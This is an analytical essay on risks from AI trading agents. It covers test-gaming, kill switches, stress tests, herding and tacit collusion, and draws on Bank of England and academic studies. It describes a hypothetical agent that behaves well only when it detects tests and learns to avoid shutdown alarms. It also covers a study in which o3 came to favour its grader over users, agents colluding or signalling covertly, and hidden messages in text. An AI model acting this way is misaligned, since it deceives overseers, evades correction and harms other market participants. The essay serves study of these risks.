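Suppose a supervisor thinks it equally likely that Flo values compliance and that Flo merely avoids detection, and Flo then passes 50 tests. If a detection-avoiding Flo could recognise every test, it would pass all 50, and the supervisor should still think the two equally likely. If it failed to recognise one test in ten and broke a rule each time, it would have only a 0.5% chance of passing all 50, so the supervisor could be almost sure that Flo values compliance. But if it failed to recognise only one test in a thousand, it would pass all 50 about 95% of the time, and the results should barely change the supervisor's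 view. The value of the tests therefore depends on how closely they resemble live trading.

Many trading tests replay historical prices, which don't respond to the agent's orders. An agent that sells a huge quantity of bonds without moving the price has good evidence that the market isn't real. Language models now often identify situations as possible tests, but Flo wouldn't need a concept of being tested to behave differently in one. If it also trained in markets that did respond, it could learn that predatory selling is profitable only when prices react to its orders. Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions under laboratory conditions, but Flo could acquire a similar habit without anyone intending it.

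Højmark and colleagues found a partial way around this in their experiment on o3, which they trained to believe that its grader rewarded different things from those its users wanted. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) illustrates the method with two styles of computer code. If researchers convince a model that its grader rewards one style, and it adopts that style, it might be trying to satisfy the grader, or it might equally have inferred that users like the style too. The researchers remove this ambiguity by training the model on invented documents which say that the grader and the users prefer different styles. The model's choice then shows whose preferences it follows, even if it can tell that it is being tested. Later versions favoured the grader, which shows that reinforcement learning, at least without safety training, can make a model put its score ahead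 of the people it serves, as Hall feared would happen with Flo.

A firm could adapt the experiment if its trading agent were built on a language model. It could give the agent documents saying that regulators want orderly prices all day but that the surveillance team checks only the close. An agent that then protected the closing price and disrupted the rest of the day would be trying not to get caught. The method assumes that the agent believes the documents, and it would not work on an agent that learns only from order flow and cannot read them.

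### Limits, switches and responsible managers

Hall accepts that training and explanation cannot make these systems fully predictable. He therefore wants every trading algorithm to have built-in stop limits and external human oversight, including a kill switch.

A limit on Val's positions works even if nobody knows why Val fails, because it caps the damage in advance. A stop-loss rule is less dependable, because the loss can grow well beyond the stop-loss level if there are few buyers, and the forced selling can deepen the original fall in price.

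A kill switch depends on people noticing the problem and knowing what to do. In August 2012 the American firm Knight Capital installed faulty trading software that sent millions of unintended orders. This was conventional software that its programmers could read line by line, yet staff took about 45 minutes to stop it, and the firm lost more than $460 million. One attempted repair made things worse because staff removed new code from the servers where it was working properly.

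Even after a prompt shutdown, the firm still holds whatever the agent has bought. If Val has bought £5 billion of government bonds when managers switch it off, somebody has to hedge or sell them, and the human traders who knew how may have left years earlier because Val outperformed them. The market also loses Val's bids when it may need them.

Like the paperclip machine, Flo might learn to avoid the switch. If the switch stopped Flo whenever an alarm went off during training, Flo would earn nothing more in that session, so it could learn to keep its trades just below the alarm's threshold. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in 2016 that some learning methods give an agent no incentive to avoid interruptions, and that developers can modify some others so that they don't either. But developers have to choose the method before training, and firms may think of a kill switch as something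 to add afterwards.

Hall argues that managers who choose a complex model over a simple one also choose the difference between the two, so they are responsible for any harm that difference causes. David Geale of the FCA likewise told the Treasury Committee that "I did not understand it" is not a defence. He said the FCA had already acted against a high-cost lender that did not adequately understand its own algorithm, but he knew of no case in which the FCA had told a firm that its management of AI was inadequate.

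The legal standard is less strict than Hall's. A senior manager must take "reasonable steps" to control the business effectively, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. A manager who ran the usual tests and studied the Shapley values might well have done so, even if the model later behaved in a way no test had revealed. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gives examples of good and poor practice, which may help to settle what counts as reasonable. Addleshaw Goddard's lawyers note that even identifying the responsible manager can be difficult. In the 2024 survey, 84% of firms using AI had someone accountable for their overall approach to it, but most split accountability for particular uses among three or more people or bodies.

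Personal responsibility makes firms cautious, and Geale credits it for their slow adoption of AI. It also favours using deep learning to find trading signals and a simpler algorithm to trade on them, which Hall recommends as less dangerous. But managers who are held responsible for a model still cannot understand how it works if nobody does.

### The dispute over stress tests

Hall's last remedy is a new kind of stress test. In an ordinary test, a bank that survives falls of 10% and 30% in share prices would probably survive a fall of 20%. Testers can't assume the same of a neural network, since Val might buy in the first two cases and sell everything in the third. They can't try every case either, because 20 market variables with ten possible values each give 100 billion billion combinations. Hall therefore wants them to search for damaging scenarios with adversarial techniques, as Goodfellow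 and his colleagues searched for damaging pixels. He also wants them to look for hidden aims, such as a tendency to amplify shocks, and to keep testing after deployment in case the agent's reaction function changes.

Such a search can find faults but cannot prove that there are none. It would be most useful against failures like the flipped signal, because Val would do nothing to hide them. A Flo that recognised the simulation could still hide its aims, but testers could make that harder by using markets that respond to its trades.

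In October 2025, Grady asked Hall whether the authorities had planned for a market crash driven by AI. Hall answered that the Bank's first system-wide stress test had not been about AI, but that a future one could use such a scenario. In its report, which UK Parliament's *AI in financial services* (2025) dates to 20 January 2026, the Treasury Committee said the Bank and the FCA must conduct "AI-specific stress testing" to prepare firms for market shocks caused by AI.

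Breeden agreed in her reply of 1 April that stress tests were valuable, but she did not promise a dedicated one. She said the Bank was analysing how AI might affect the economy and markets, so that its regular stress tests would cover a wide enough range of outcomes. It was also adding AI scenarios to tests of how firms cope with cyber-attacks and breakdowns, and simulating markets with international partners to learn when AI agents might amplify stress.

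The committee and the Bank mostly argued about whether firms could survive a shock caused by AI. Hall also asks for tests of the trading systems themselves, and neither the recommendation nor the reply commits anyone to these. The Bank's simulations come closest, but it uses them to study how AI agents behave in general, not to examine the systems that particular firms use. Regulators are unlikely to examine those systems. Geale told the committee that he wouldn't expect his supervisors to look at individual models, because they are not coders, and that the FCA would probably not spot a rogue piece of data. Adversarial testing would therefore fall mainly to the firms, which have good reason to look for faults that would cost them money but less reason to look for profitable behaviour that harms everyone else.

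## Herding and collusion among many trading agents

A firm can test its own trading system thoroughly and still not know how many other firms run something similar. If every firm's copy of Val sold on the same afternoon for the same sensible reason, the market could collapse even though each firm would find nothing wrong with its own system. This would be herding, in which many traders act alike at once because they copy one another or respond alike to the same signal, and it can ruin everyone involved. Hall also worries about collusion, in which traders restrain competition, with or without an explicit agreement, and so keep their profits above the competitive level at other people's expense.

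### How success could make a market brittle

In Hall's account, Val's success makes herding likely. He argues that once Val's results have attracted capital and other firms have copied the best design, nobody has a financial reason to fund an alternative. Prices are then closer to fair value than before, but the people who might have bought when Val sold by mistake have left the market.

Hall assumes that firms will set their models to exploit what they know rather than to explore, that the models will be able to take in all readable data, and that one model will trade over both short and long periods. Each assumption removes a way for models to differ. He accepts that Val and similar models might be as diverse as human traders if firms used different data, settings and time horizons.

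Crowding also encourages funds to borrow. Suppose a trade earns 1% on the assets involved. Ignoring interest, a fund with assets worth 10 times its capital earns 10% on that capital. If competitors reduce the gain to 0.2%, the fund needs assets worth 50 times its capital to earn the same 10%. A 2% fall in the assets would then cost the fund all of its capital, rather than 20%.

Hall's precedent is Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund that bet that small price gaps between similar securities would close. By the end of 1997 it had borrowed roughly $25 for every dollar of its own, and banks and other funds copied its trades. When Russia defaulted in August 1998, the gaps widened, many firms tried to leave the same positions, and LTCM lost more than $4 billion within months. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York organised a rescue by the fund's creditors. Hall notes that LTCM's risk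 calculations didn't include data from periods as volatile as 1987.

The 1998 precedent fits Hall's argument about crowding and borrowing, but it fits less well with his suspicion that markets are varied partly because people can't think of everything. Each trader notices different things, so their errors partly cancel out, and somebody is usually willing to take the other side of a trade. Perfectly rational agents with a single all-knowing model would lose that variety. Yet the traders of 1998 had human limits and still crowded into the same positions, as did the managers of many quantitative share funds that lost heavily in the same week of August 2007. The Bank of England's November 2026 report describes hedge funds that borrow heavily to pursue similar strategies in several countries' government bonds. Human limits don't guarantee diversity, though Hall needs only the weaker claim that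 neural networks would reduce it further.

Hall draws on the work of the ecologist Robert Ulanowicz, who found that natural ecosystems cluster in a range where they are fairly efficient but keep enough spare capacity to absorb shocks. A regulator can't work out from this how much variety a bond market needs. Hall also thinks AI may well increase diversity at first and reduce it later. This makes his prediction hard to check, because greater diversity today would be consistent with it.

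### Whether AI agents follow the crowd

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve working paper, reports the most direct experiment on copying. Hansen and Lee repeated a 2009 study in which 32 finance professionals in London traded an imaginary asset worth either 0 or 100. Eight traders take turns, and each sees the price, the earlier trades and a private signal that is right 70% of the time. Before seeing the signal, traders state what they would do if it were good and if it were bad, so the researchers can tell who would ignore it.

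Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with four language models, the newest of which was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and averaged the results:

| Version of the game | People who bought on good news and sold on bad | AI agents who did so |
|---|---|---|
| Price responds fully to each trade | 46% | 61% |
| Price responds slowly | 51% | 97% |

When the price responds fully to trades, it already reflects everything the earlier trades revealed, so traders should always follow their own signal. When the price responds slowly, a run of purchases can be better evidence than a trader's own signal, and herding can be profitable. Herding was the best choice in just over a third of the AI agents' decisions in the version with slow price responses, but they never herded.

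The agents' written reasoning makes this look less like good judgement. In one session, four sales in a row pushed the price down to 15.52. An agent bought even on a bad signal, reasoning that a 30% chance of 100 is worth 30. It ignored the four sales, which strongly suggested the asset was worth nothing.

Hansen and Lee then told the agents when herding was the best choice. In the slow version they now herded in 47% of decisions, although herding was optimal in 82%, and their average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. The abstract describes this as guiding the agents to maximise profit, but agents told only to act as professional traders who maximise their firm's profits behaved much like the others. The agents herded only when the prompt identified the situations in which herding was the best choice. A trading firm wouldn't have that information, but training on profit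 might teach an agent to recognise such situations, and a firm would want it to because the payoffs are higher.

This experiment leaves out most of what worries Hall. Each trader had a private signal, but many copies of Val would read the same data, so they could all sell without copying one another. Hansen and Lee say they did not study the risk of many firms using similar models, but one of their side experiments gives a hint of it. When they used red for good news and green for bad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded in the wrong direction every time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected, so newer models may avoid this error, but a market made up only of the older model would have had no other kind of trader to correct it.

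An agent that ignores other traders may still follow an analyst. *Fin-Bias* (2026) asked language models to rate investments after reading analysts' reports. Agreement with the analyst rose sharply when the report included the analyst's rating, averaging above 90% for many models. If thousands of agents read the same report, they could herd without seeing any trades.

### Why better models may act more alike

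Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied this kind of herding. They split each agent's trade into a part that pushes the price towards fair value and a remainder, which might come from a reaction to a recent trend or a news story. If the remainders are independent, they mostly cancel out in a large market. If they are correlated, some of the error survives however many agents there are. For N agents whose remainders each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average remainder is:

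(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding agents shrinks only the first term. Ross and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.021 for one model and a floor of about 0.010. With those figures, the average of 100 agents would have a variance of about 0.010, compared with 0.0002 if their errors were independent.

These estimates come from giving seven language models 64 trading scenarios and comparing the remainders for all 21 pairs of models. The remainders were more correlated in pairs that scored higher on general tests of ability. Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Requiring firms to use different suppliers might therefore do little to restore diversity. However, each model appears in six pairs, so the statistical evidence is weaker than it would be from 21 independent pairs.

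They also simulated a market over 100 rounds in which the asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random, prices followed the true value more closely, which is the efficiency that Hall expects from Val. When only language models traded, the average error was between 1.3 and 2.1 points, depending on the model.

Then they gave every agent eight comments a round claiming that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high. When the true value rose to 120, an agent that accepted the comments would estimate it at below 100 and sell when it should buy. With only language models trading, the average error reached five to seven times that of a market of random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models tested, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, against 54% and 68% for the other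 two. All three had traded in the right direction every time when the comments were harmless.

The market simulation is better evidence about shared misinformation than about model capability. The researchers gave every agent the same false story, which could have synchronised weak models too, and three models are too few to establish a trend. The simulation had no human investors to buy from the misled agents, which would be a serious omission in a study of today's markets but fits Hall's scenario, in which those investors have already left. Ross and colleagues come close to testing Hall's prediction, although they do not cite him.

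### Restraint without an agreement

Agents like Flo could cause a different problem by learning to trade less aggressively. Suppose Flo and one rival both detect that a bond is underpriced. If both buy slowly, the price stays low and each earns 3 a round. If one buys aggressively, it earns 5 in that round, but the other then starts buying aggressively too, and both earn 1 a round after that.

Let d be the weight an agent gives to the next round's profit compared with this round's. Continued restraint is worth 3 + 3d + 3d² + …, or 3/(1 − d). Breaking ranks is worth 5 + d/(1 − d). Restraint is at least as good if d is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. At d = 0.9, restraint is worth 30 and breaking ranks 14. At d = 0.4, restraint is worth 5 and breaking ranks about 5.7.

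In a footnote, Hall says that cooperation fails if the "discount factor" is very high. Economists normally use that term for d, and a high d makes cooperation easier. He presumably means the discount rate, which measures impatience. A d of 0.5 corresponds to a discount rate of 100% per round. When a round lasts less than a second, impatience hardly matters, but d also reflects the chance that the rival will still be trading in the next round.

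Hall goes on to say that all the players will cooperate if they understand the game, which is too strong. If each expects the other to buy aggressively every time, aggression is the best response, so both outcomes are consistent with the theory. Restraint is also harder to sustain with more traders. If n traders share a profit equally, and any of them can take all of it once but nobody earns anything afterwards, restraint requires d to be at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two traders and 0.9 for ten.

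### Simulated speculators that learned to collude

Theory allows both outcomes, so researchers have to find out which one learning agents reach. Dou, Goldstein and Ji, whose work Hall cites, adapted Albert Kyle's standard 1985 model of informed trading. A few speculators know what an asset is worth. Other people trade for unrelated reasons, some of them at random, and a market maker sets the price after seeing the combined orders. The speculators use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which an agent keeps a table of the profit it expects from each order in each situation. It usually picks the order with the highest expected profit but sometimes tries others. The speculators can't send messages or see one another's orders, and nobody tells them to cooperate.

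The researchers compared the speculators' profits with what they would earn as competitors and as a cartel. Hall reports that in some environments, profits came close to those of a full cartel. The speculators reached those profits in different ways depending on how much random trading, or noise, there was.

When there was little noise, the speculators learned a price-trigger strategy. Each trades cautiously while the price behaves as expected. A large unexpected move suggests that somebody has traded aggressively, so the others trade aggressively too for a while, which makes being the first to do so unprofitable. This resembles the repeated game above, except that the speculators have to infer a rival's behaviour from the price.

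When there was a lot of noise, the speculators couldn't tell from the price who had traded more aggressively than the rest, but they still became too cautious because of a flaw in how they learned. For example, suppose a large order earns 20 or loses 10 with equal probability, for an average of 5, while a small order always earns 4. A speculator that loses on its first two large orders, which happens a quarter of the time, may stop placing them and never discover that they are better on average. Bad luck is less misleading with small orders because their results vary less. All the speculators use the same learning method, so they tend to make the same mistake, and their shared caution keeps profits high.

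This high-noise result has features of both herding and collusion. The speculators keep profits above the competitive level, as in collusion, but Hansen and Lee's definition of collusion as deliberate coordination would exclude it. The cause is closer to herding, and more varied learning methods would probably weaken the effect. UK competition law prohibits agreements and concerted practices, and it would have difficulty with either route because the speculators never agree on anything.

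Collusion matters to the FPC because it made prices in the simulated market less informative and the market less liquid. Prices were less informative because speculators who held back put less of their information into them. Lower liquidity made it harder to trade without moving the price. A pension fund selling bonds in such a market would get a worse deal even on a calm day.

Critics had already questioned similar experiments with algorithms that set shop prices. Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel argued in 2022 that Q-learning is too slow for collusion to be a realistic threat, since the algorithms can need hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. Ibrahim Abada, Xavier Lambin and Nikolay Tchakarov argued in 2024 that high prices can result from poor exploration, and that more sophisticated algorithms might compete harder. The point about exploration applies well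 to the high-noise speculators but less well to those that punish aggression. Slow learning is less of an obstacle for language models, which are already trained. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found in 2024 that pricing agents built on GPT-4 quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude.

### Shaping rivals and signalling to them

Dou's speculators treat their rivals as part of the environment. A more sophisticated agent could recognise that its rivals are learning too and act to influence what they learn, which researchers call opponent shaping. In the 2017 paper that Hall cites, Foerster and colleagues built agents that calculated how their own behaviour would change the other agent's next learning step. Two of these agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma learned to cooperate and to retaliate, while ordinary learners mostly betrayed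 each other. If Flo noticed that a rival retrained every night, it could make the rival's aggressive trades unprofitable during the day, even at some cost to itself, until the rival learned to trade less aggressively.

The original method worked best when an agent knew a lot about how its opponent learned, and trading firms keep that information secret. In 2022 Chris Lu and colleagues removed the need for a detailed model of the opponent, but they used simple games and let the agent play against many opponents that were each starting to learn afresh. Nobody has shown that an agent could do this in a real market with thousands of participants.

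Hall says that such interactions can change an agent's reward function as well as its behaviour. In standard reinforcement learning they change only the behaviour, because the reward formula stays as the developers wrote it. This matters for supervision because a firm could regularly check Flo's formula, find it unchanged and miss that Flo had learned to collude from its rivals. Hall's recommendation to keep testing agents after deployment makes sense whether or not the reward function changes.

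He also worries that agents will develop ways of communicating that people can't interpret. Human bidders have used numbers as code. In an American auction of radio licences in 1996–97, the telephone company US West ended some of its bids with 378, the number of a licence it wanted a rival to stop bidding for. People worked out the code because it referred to something they recognised. Two trading agents could learn to associate a pattern of order sizes with restraint because both earned more after it appeared, and there would be no codebook for an investigator to find. Language models could also hide messages in ordinary text, a risk that Sumeet Motwani and colleagues studied in 2024.

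### How alignment researchers classify these risks

Lewis Hammond and colleagues give a broader account in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. They distinguish three kinds of failure. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may conflict, and agents may collude by cooperating when people want them to compete. They also list seven factors that make failures more likely, including selection pressures, network effects and destabilising dynamics.

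Flo's restraint is plainly collusion in this scheme. Herding is harder to place, because the copies of Val aren't trying to coordinate or fight. It fits better among the risk factors, which include similar systems failing together and feedback loops like those in a flash crash. Hall's argument that capital flows to the best performer describes a selection pressure, and he adds detail on how this selection works in finance. Hammond and colleagues also consider problems he mostly leaves out, such as agents that can't make credible promises to each other.

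Bad behaviour could also spread from one agent to another. If a firm ran many agents as a team and one successfully evaded a risk limit, the whole team could start doing the same. Agents at rival firms would find it harder to copy one another, because they see only each other's orders and prices and often can't tell whether an order broke a rule. If they copied a profitable trick without noticing that a regulator had punished it, fining one firm's agent for spoofing would do little to deter the rest.

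### From Hall's worry to the Bank's

Hall's public position has grown more urgent since 2024, when he presented these risks as a thought experiment. In October 2025 he told the Treasury Committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He named herding and closer links between key sectors, such as gilt trading, as possible risks. By November 2026, according to Jakubowski, he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity. The 2024 speech focused on collusion and amplification. It discussed liquidity less, mainly noting that it worsened in Dou's simulations. Agents could threaten liquidity by colluding to offer worse prices, or by all withdrawing their offers at once.

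Hall stressed in 2024 that he was speaking only for himself, but the Bank as a whole has since also moved towards his view. In April 2026 it told MPs that its tests of AI risks would focus on herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). In June Breeden said the question was no longer only whether firms could use models well, but also whether the system could observe and contain the models' combined behaviour. The Bank's November report, which sets out the view of the whole FPC, refers to recent incidents that illustrated how hard it is to control "multi-agent dynamics".

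Business Quarter reports that the FPC has also considered how widespread use of autonomous agents could speed up movements of deposits as well as investments, leaving banks and regulators less time to react. If a million savers had agents that moved their money in response to the same rumour, a bank could lose deposits faster than it could sell assets. The committee noted that such harm could occur even if every agent did what its owner wanted. It wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority.

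The Bank of England is building a simulated market, Project Logos, with the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and Germany's Bundesbank. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), some of the portfolio managers will be language models and others will follow fixed rules. The researchers will compare how the two groups interpret information, allocate capital and respond to constraints, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less correlated. This should help to show whether language models herd more than the algorithms they might replace, but BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026 and gave no results. The project's stated aims don't include collusion, and its portfolio managers are closer to Hall's Val than to his Flo.
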